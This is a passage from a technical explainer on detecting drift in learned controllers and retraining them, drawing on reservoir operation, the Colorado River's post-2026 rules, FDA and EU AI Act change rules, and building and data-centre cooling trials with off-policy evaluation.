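| All years, each weighted 10% less than the one after it | 69 | 82 | 79 |

A twenty-year window is again a reasonable compromise. Weighting recent years more heavily does about as well and avoids a sudden change in the estimate when an extreme year drops out of the window.

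Twenty years contain few droughts, though, and a policy needs to be trained on many. The agency can estimate the present mean from recent data and still use all sixty years as examples of how wet and dry years follow one another. If the present mean is 100 million below the old one, the simplest method is to subtract 100 million from each old year's inflow.

Knowing the cause allows a better correction. If the catchment now yields less runoff from the same rain, the analyst can adjust the runoff model to match and run sixty years of measured rain through it to produce an inflow record for the catchment as it is now. If demand has changed, the analyst can keep the old inflows and replace the demand curve. If rain is declining, past weather can't show how far the decline will go, so the agency should add projected scenarios in which the decline either continues until the next review or stops.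 The share of each kind should reflect how likely the agency thinks it is.

Water managers on the Colorado River faced a similar choice. One option in the Department of the Interior's *Record of Decision* (2026) would have set Lake Powell's annual release at 65 per cent of the river's average natural flow over three years, or about 6.7 million acre-feet at the average flow of the last seven years. Another would have used a ten-year average, along with reservoir levels and deliveries. The Department adopted neither formula. A three-year average responds quickly to a real decline, but on the invented river its standard error would be 173 million cubic metres, or 17 per cent of mean flow.

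### Testing and parallel running

The retrained policy must pass the original tests as well as new ones based on the diagnosis, because the alarm may have been false or wet years may return, and a policy trained mostly on drought might keep the lake too full to catch a flood. The years that caused the alarm are now training data, so the agency needs fresh scenarios for the new tests. If even a policy with perfect foresight could not meet the original delivery target now, the agency should announce a new target. Quietly lowering the pass mark for one policy would hide the loss of water from the people who depend on it.

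Before the new policy takes over, the agency should run it on live data while operators follow the old policy or the fallback and record what the new one would have done. This can reveal missing inputs, wrong units and releases that no experienced operator would make.

The comparison needs two versions. In the first, both policies get the real lake level each day, so the agency can compare their decisions in the same situation. But the real level depends on the old policy's past releases, so the agency can't use this version to learn what the new policy would have achieved. In the second, the new policy controls a simulated lake that receives the measured inflows. Over a year, the simulated and real lake levels may become very different.

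The agency should run the old and new policies in parallel for at least one wet and one dry season. This is a good way to find faults, but a year or so is too short to measure reliability. During the handover, the agency can limit how far the new policy's releases differ from the old policy's and keep the old policy ready to restore.

### Changing a dam's manual

At a US dam with federal flood space, the operator usually can't adopt a new flood rule on its own, because the Army Corps of Engineers sets the flood rules in a water control manual. To revise a manual, Corps engineers compare alternatives, review the environmental effects, consult the public and get approval from a higher office. Corps regulations call for a review of each manual at least every ten years, but a review doesn't have to lead to a revision.

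The work that led to Lake Mendocino's new manual began in 2014, and the Corps approved the manual in 2025. In the meantime, the operators ran forecast-based trials under deviations, which are temporary departures from a manual that the Corps can approve. The trials also supplied evidence for the permanent change. After an alarm, an agency could likewise use a fallback under a deviation first and fully revise the manual later. But a revision based on lower inflows would also need the Corps's Tier 2 study.

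### The Colorado River

Changing the rules is harder when several governments must agree. Seven states negotiated the Colorado River Compact in 1922, after a run of wet years. According to The Fence Post's *Feds plot new plan for the Colorado River's next 10 years*, the compact granted the upper and lower basins 7.5 million acre-feet a year each, based on an average flow of 18 million. A 1944 treaty promised Mexico another 1.5 million. Figures from the Colorado River Research Group imply an average natural flow of about 15 million over the twentieth century, and the average for the last seven years is 10.3 million. The Upper Basin has never used its full share, which helped delay shortages.

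The 2007 guidelines for Lake Powell and Lake Mead, the large reservoir downstream, tied cuts in deliveries to the level of Lake Mead. Arizona and Nevada together received 333,000 acre-feet a year less when the lake was projected to fall to 1,075 feet, 417,000 less below 1,050 feet and 500,000 less below 1,025 feet. The triggers were clear, but the cuts were too small. The Department of the Interior estimates evaporation and other losses at and below Lake Mead at about 1.3 million acre-feet a year, more than twice the largest cut.

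The states and the federal government took further measures in 2014, 2019 and 2024, but the reservoirs kept falling. Lake Powell's releases still averaged 8.5 million acre-feet a year from 2008 to 2026, slightly above the usual minimum. By August 2026, Lakes Powell and Mead together held 12.5 million acre-feet, the least since Lake Powell began filling in 1963. Releases had stayed near normal while storage ran down, and a reservoir policy that does this can keep water users from noticing that the river is drying.

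Everyone involved knew that the 2007 guidelines would expire in 2026. The Department gives the date as 30 September, while the Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations* gives it as the end of the year. Those dates match the ends of the operating years for Lake Powell and Lake Mead respectively, which may explain the difference. The Bureau, which runs the dams, began asking for ideas for a replacement in June 2022. The states had still not agreed when the Interior Secretary signed the replacement on 21 August 2026.

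Under the replacement, a framework sets outer limits until 2036, including annual releases from Lake Powell of 5 to 12 million acre-feet and cuts to the Lower Basin states of up to 3 million. Within those limits, the Department expects to issue new operating rules every two years. The rules for 2027 and 2028 cut the Lower Basin's 7.5 million acre-feet by 1.25 million. Arizona would lose 760,000 acre-feet, California 440,000 and Nevada 50,000, but this division depends on agreements among the states. Without them, the Secretary will divide the cut according to existing law.

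Two-year rules can respond to the river much sooner than rules that last nineteen years. But the Department plans to review each set after one year of operation so that it can issue the next set ten months later. One year of data provides a lot of information about how much water is in the lakes but very little about the river's long-term mean. The Department should therefore use the reviews to adjust releases to current storage, and use a longer record to estimate the trend.

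The Department also had to assess a framework whose later rules don't exist yet. It used methods for decision-making under deep uncertainty to model one possible set of rules across many inflow scenarios. This shows how the framework could work, but the actual rules may differ.

Nevada sued within days. The decision could cut the state's 300,000 acre-feet by as much as 213,556, or 71 per cent (Heath, 2026, *Nevada sues Interior over cuts to 'already meager' Colorado River water allocation*). In October, Arizona asked to join the suit (Casanova, 2026, *Arizona Joins Nevada’s Lawsuit Challenging Federal Colorado River Plan*). By 6 November, the federal government had asked for more time to respond (Klepp, 2026, *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit*). The Research Group said in its December report that judges' decisions were replacing bargaining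 between the states.

The new rules already apply to Lake Powell, and those for Lake Mead take effect in January 2027. The wide limits let the Department act without an agreement, but they exposed each state to a far larger loss than the one planned for the next two years.

### Approving changes in advance

US regulators handle a similar problem with medical devices that use AI. Under a law passed in December 2022, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve a plan for future changes. Under the agency's guidance for AI software, the plan should describe each change, assess its risks, and explain how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain, test and release the software. If an update stays within the plan and passes the tests, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. Changes outside the plan may need a new review.

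The Colorado framework mainly limits the results of future decisions, such as the size of a cut, and leaves the method for making those decisions fairly open. A device plan also fixes the method and the tests in advance. A learned reservoir policy needs limits on its releases because even a sound retraining method can produce a bad one. It also needs a fixed method and tests, since a release within the limits can still be a poor choice.

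The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, which include AI used as a safety component in supplying water. A policy that controls a dam's releases might qualify, depending on its role. The supplier must have a plan for monitoring the system's performance throughout its life. If the operator has reason to think the system presents a risk, the operator must inform the supplier and stop using the system, which is practical only if a fallback is ready. If a system keeps learning, changes that the supplier specified in the original assessment don't require a new assessment.

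The Act originally set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as water supply, so operators should check the date in the current law. The Act also doesn't specify how small a change the monitoring must detect, or how soon, so a supplier could formally comply with a test that would take sixty years to detect that a river is drying.

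The invented agency could decide in advance who has the authority to make each change. Operators could start the fallback on the day of an alarm. The engineering team could install a retrained policy if it passed the approved tests and changed planned deliveries by no more than 25 million cubic metres a year. Larger changes would go to the agency's board. Only the board could change the promise of 900 million, after consulting the people who rely on it.

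## Using these methods for learned controllers outside water management

The methods described so far suit reservoirs because a dam doesn't change the rain, the mass balance gives the exact effect of a release on storage, and physics gives some idea of how a river is likely to change with warming. The main drawback of reservoirs is that each year provides only one wet season to learn from. Learned controllers also run cooling plants, heat pumps and batteries, where data may arrive every five minutes but at least one of the reservoir's advantages is often missing.

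### When the inputs react to the controller

Replaying old inflows is a fair test of a new reservoir policy because the river would have delivered the same water whatever the operators did. Much of a data centre's cooling can be tested the same way, since neither the weather nor the servers' workload normally depends on fan speed. Replaying old demand is less reliable, even for a reservoir, because demand can depend on the policy. If more reliable deliveries lead farmers to plant orchards, which need water every year, the old demand curve will no longer apply.

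Markets react quickly to a controller's trades. Suppose electricity costs $40 per megawatt-hour at night and $100 in the evening, and an analyst tests a battery policy on these recorded prices. For a fleet that moves 800 megawatt-hours a day, this test gives a profit of $48,000 a day. But the fleet's buying raises the night price and its selling lowers the evening price. If that narrows the gap from $60 to $20, the daily profit is only $16,000. Testing on more years of recorded prices wouldn't reveal the error. The analyst needs a model of how prices respond, or a live trial that starts with a few batteries and gradually adds more.

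A controller can also wear out the equipment it runs. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) calls change from outside "passive" and change caused by the controller's own actions "active". In its example, a robot receives a daily reward of 8 for walking to its task and 10 for running, but running wears down its motors and reduces all later rewards. Suppose each day of running cuts later rewards by 1 per cent. Over 100 days, a robot that always runs receives a total of 634, against 800 for one that always walks. On any given day, however, the reward for running is 25 per cent higher, so a method that treats the wear as outside change will recommend running every day. The Baba policies, which started the turbines up to three times as often as the operators did, could cause this kind of drift.

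### When nobody knows the balance

Heat in a building, like water in a reservoir, is conserved, but engineers rarely know how much comes from sunshine and people or escapes through the walls. Without those figures, a simulator learned from logs can get cause and effect wrong. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotel cooling controller first trained in such a simulator, which predicted what would happen next from the most similar moments in the building's logs. The old controls had opened the chilled-water valve when rooms were hot, so for some units the simulator linked an open valve with a hot room. For most units, moving the valve in the simulator had no effect. Ali and colleagues abandoned the simulator and now train the controller directly on the recorded events.

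Testing such a simulator on held-back days might not expose the problem, because the old controls ran the building on those days too. A better check is to move the valve on purpose, within safe limits and at times unrelated to room temperature, and compare the real response with the simulated one.

A controller that keeps learning in service can develop similar errors. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, ran a learned heating controller in an Indiana house for a month. Its model of the house drifted until the estimated effective window area was negative, which implied that sunshine cooled the rooms. The controller still saved energy, so the energy bill alone would not have revealed the error. The operator should set limits on physical parameters in advance and treat a breach as an alarm.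 Mulayim and colleagues also warn that a network fault can stop a command from reaching the thermostat while the log records it as carried out. The controller then learns from a change that never happened, so it should confirm that each new setting took effect before using the data.

### Estimating a policy's value from old logs

If no simulator is good enough, an analyst can try off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new policy would have performed from logs made under an old one. The simplest version, inverse propensity scoring, is

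V(new) ≈ (1/n) × Σ [π_new(a | x) / π_old(a | x)] × r

Each of the n log entries has a situation x, an action a and a reward r. The fraction is the probability that the new policy would take that action, divided by the probability that the old one would. Actions that are more likely under the new policy than under the old one therefore count for more.

In each situation, the old policy must sometimes have taken every action the new one might take. A rule curve or an ordinary thermostat always does the same thing in the same situation, so its logs usually don't meet this condition. Long sequences of decisions are also a problem, because the weight of a sequence is the product of the probability ratios for its individual actions. If the new policy is 1.5 times as likely to take each of 24 hourly actions in a day, that day gets a weight of about 17,000, and a few such days can determine the whole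 estimate.

The formula also assumes that the environment stays the same. In an invented example, a cooling plant has two settings, A and B. The old policy picks A at random on 75 per cent of days and B on the rest, and the new policy would reverse those shares. A always scores 10, but B gets worse each year as a part wears out with age.

| Year | Score for setting B | Old policy's average | New policy's average |
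|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 12 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 11.5 | 14.5 |
| 3 | 14 | 11 | 13 |
| 4 | 12 | 10.5 | 11.5 |
| 6 | 8 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

Inverse propensity scoring on logs from the first four years estimates the new policy's average score at 13.75, 2.5 more than the old policy scored. By year 6 the new policy scores 8.5, 1 less than the old one. The estimate is therefore 5.25 too high for year 6, and taking more readings in the same four years would not reduce that bias.

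One remedy is to estimate the new policy's value separately for each year, fit a trend and extend it. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, Narita and colleagues, 2025) uses a method of this type, called Prognosticator, for comparison. In the example, extending the trend gives the right answer of 8.5. But if daily scores vary with a standard deviation of 5, it also raises the standard error from about 0.5 to 1.6. If the wear stops after year 4, the extended trend is off by 3 and the plain average by only 2.25. An agency deciding whether to extend a trend in river flow faces the same choice.

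Shimizu and colleagues' own method relies on patterns that repeat. To estimate a policy's value next July, it can reweight log entries from past Julys, then correct for other changes with a regression model. The remaining bias is the average error in the model's estimate of how rewards change between the logged dates and the target date. The plant in the example has no seasons, so any reduction in bias depends on the regression. The bias falls from 5.25 to about 1 if the model captures 80 per cent of the decline, but doesn't fall at all if it captures none. The method did much better than existing ones on synthetic data and on real data from a recommendation system, where habits differ between weekdays and weekends. But it treats each decision as separate, so it can't account for water or heat carried over to the next day.

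Neither method handles active change. Chandak and colleagues developed OPEN for that case. It first estimates how well the new policy would have done in each past period, then how that performance would have changed from one period to the next with the new policy in use. For the robot, this means estimating how earnings from walking change while the robot walks, even if it mostly ran when the logs were made. OPEN allows conditions to change but assumes that the way they change stays fixed. That assumption would fail for the catchments in southwestern Australia that kept their old relationship between rain and runoff through twenty years of drying and then lost it.

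### How long real controllers have been tested

Most learned controllers have had little time in real buildings. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier review, which found that only 11 per cent of studies on reinforcement learning for buildings had applied it in a real building. Mulayim and colleagues found a total of only 43 days of earlier peer-reviewed tests in homes.

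Some of the longest trials of learned controllers have been in data centres. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies for two server rooms in China on 15 to 20 months of logs, without a simulator. They chose among the policies partly by off-policy evaluation, then ran the chosen ones for over 2,000 hours during 2024. The air-cooling units used 14 to 21 per cent less energy per unit of server energy than under the old controls, and the rooms never got too hot. The main long-term test ran the learned controls for 14 days, then the old controls for 14 days.

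This is good evidence that the policy worked in 2024. Zhan and colleagues suggest retraining every few months to keep up with slow change, but they don't report testing this. Most of the new logs would come from the learned policy and would contain little data on actions it avoids.

Meta has used a learned policy for much longer, starting with a pilot in one data-centre region in 2021. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports average savings of 20 per cent in fan energy and 4 per cent in water. A physics-based simulator let engineers train the policy on conditions that had not yet occurred. The pilot ran long enough to reveal some kinds of drift, but Meta published the savings as an average, so readers can't tell whether they shrank from year to year.

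In home heating, a learned controller can hide a change in the house it heats. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) simulated versions of a house with worse insulation and windows. The controller kept most versions within about 0.1°C of the comfort range on average, but used more energy in every one. An operator who tracked only comfort would have missed the damage, just as a water agency can miss a drying river by tracking only deliveries. Energy use, adjusted for the weather, is the indicator to watch.

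The researchers also trained a controller for a real house in Madrid and ran it there from 24 March to 5 April 2026. It kept the rooms comfortable apart from brief overheating. In simulation, its worst errors had come in the coldest months, when one bedroom fell up to 2°C below the comfort range. Because the trial took place in early spring, it couldn't test the controller's performance in midwinter cold.

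The Indiana trial shows how drift can distort a measured saving. Mulayim and colleagues estimated that the learned controller saved 20.9 per cent of heating energy (95 per cent interval 2.6 to 38.3). Part of the saving came from keeping the house cooler, and the occupants complained of discomfort three times. Adjusted for indoor temperature, the saving was 8 per cent. The comparison data came from the winter of 2022–23 and the trial ran in early 2025, so any change to the house or its equipment in between would look like an effect of the controller.

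Ali and colleagues have been more cautious with their hotel controller. It makes recommendations for 104 cooling units, but nobody carries them out. After a sixty-day replay, they concluded that the controller was fit to take over, but that only a live trial could show whether it beat the existing controls. They treat off-policy evaluation as a guide only to the direction of any change. To measure savings, they use a separate model of the building's energy use, fitted only to days when the old controls were running. In another hotel, that model predicted total use over 46 held-back days to within 0.07 per cent.

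The hotel controller retrains every night, with a penalty for moving away from the current policy. This limits each night's change but not the total. If the recommended valve opening rose by 0.1 percentage points a night, it would be about 36 points higher after a year. Ali and colleagues score each new version on held-back Sundays, which usually have weather much like that of the training days. They should also compare each version with a frozen copy of the first approved policy.

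The Danish sea-gate controller relearns its policy whenever a new forecast arrives. *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control* describes this as accounting for rising seas automatically. That is plausible because the forecast includes the sea level, but the simulator uses fixed monthly averages for the streams that flow into the fjord. If heavier rain increased those flows, the controller's policy would still be based on the old averages.

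The researchers tested the controller in simulation on three 3-day periods from 2018. It kept the fjord within its safe range throughout, compared with 63 to 82 per cent of the time for a baseline that followed the operators' guidelines, although the baseline never left that range by more than 2 centimetres. The forecasts were the actual sea levels, give or take half a centimetre, so the result is closer to a perfect-foresight benchmark than to a test of normal operation. A simple test of slow drift would be to repeat the simulations with the sea 10, 20 and 30 centimetres higher and more water in the streams.

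### Taking turns with the old controller

Some systems, unlike reservoirs, allow a live comparison between controllers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes trials in two commercial buildings in which a learned cooling controller and the existing one ran on alternate days. The researchers discarded the two hours after each handover and compared days with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. Slow drift affects both controllers almost equally, so it largely cancels out of the comparison. The method works because the effects of one day's cooling mostly fade within hours, whereas a reservoir may take years to recover from one bad release decision.

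An operator could continue the comparison after approval by running the old controller one day in ten. If daily energy use varies by 10 per cent after adjustment for weather and load, the operator could measure the saving over a year with a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. That is just precise enough to detect a fall in the saving from 15 per cent to 10 per cent from one year to the next.

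### Minutes, days and summers

Five-minute logging produces about 105,000 readings a year, but neighbouring readings are nearly the same. If the correlation between them is 0.99, a year's readings contain about as much information on the mean as 530 independent ones. With these readings, the earlier CUSUM chart with a limit of 8 would detect a sudden shift of half a standard deviation in roughly 20 days, compared with 29 years with one reading a year. It would give a false alarm about every 17 months.

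This helps with a stuck valve or a clogged filter, but not with changes that appear only once a year. A chiller that is losing capacity may easily meet demand until the hottest week of summer. Ten years of five-minute data contain over a million readings but only ten such weeks, so the operator should test the chiller at full load every spring instead of waiting for the problem to appear in the logs.

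Engineers can list many likely causes of drift in a building, such as worn parts and new tenants, and simulate each one. Nobody can confidently make such a list for a trading policy, because rivals change their strategies on purpose. Short approval periods and strict loss limits therefore make more sense for trading than a thirty-year stress test.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Researchers usually compare reinforcement-learning methods on shared sets of simulated tasks. *Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues, 2025) offers six tasks based on real problems, including a dam, a small power grid and currency trading. It labels only the trading task as non-stationary. On the dam task, a learned policy beat four simple rules, one of which chose releases at random, over 13 one-year test episodes. Thirteen years are too few to reveal rare failures, and one-year episodes can't include a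 drought that builds over several years.

Other benchmarks do include change. Salaorni and colleagues list the Real-World RL Suite, which covers non-stationarity in artificial control tasks. *ADAPT* (2026) tests heating and cooling controllers by moving them between summer and winter and between Stockholm and Arizona. This resembles Klemeš's differential split-sample test and is a good test of whether a policy tolerates a different climate, but it doesn't test whether an operator would notice a gradual change or retrain the policy at the right time.

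Researchers could adapt the dam task to do that, since users can change its settings. Episodes could last thirty years, with inflow falling by 0.5 per cent a year in half of them and only natural wet and dry spells in the rest. The score should include detection delay, false alarms and performance after retraining, as well as the usual reward.

### Where each method applies

| Method | Condition it needs | What to use if the condition fails |
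|---|---|---|
| Trend and step tests | A long, consistent record, corrected for known changes | Data pooled from similar sites, or a range of assumed trends |
| Limit on the chance of failure over the service life | Scenarios that cover the likely changes | A short approval period and hard limits on actions |
| Perfect-foresight benchmark | A sound simulator, and inputs that don't react to the policy | Live comparison with the current controller |
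| Held-back blocks | Inputs that don't react, and contrasting periods in the record | A live trial that starts small and runs through every season |
| Water-balance checks on the simulator | A quantity that the system conserves and someone can measure | Small deliberate changes to the real system |
| Stress-test grid | A list of plausible changes | Strict loss limits and frequent reviews |
| Re-optimisation on recent data | Data that arrive faster than the system drifts | A cautious fixed policy |
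| CUSUM chart | A stable reference, with seasons and persistence removed | Regular days under the old controller |
| Frozen copy of the policy, run in a simulator | Inputs that don't react to the policy | The old policy kept running at a few sites |
| Parallel running before a handover | A simulator for estimating results | Parallel running to find faults, then a small live trial |
| Fallback rule | A simple rule that is safe without the suspect data or model | A safe shutdown or manual control |
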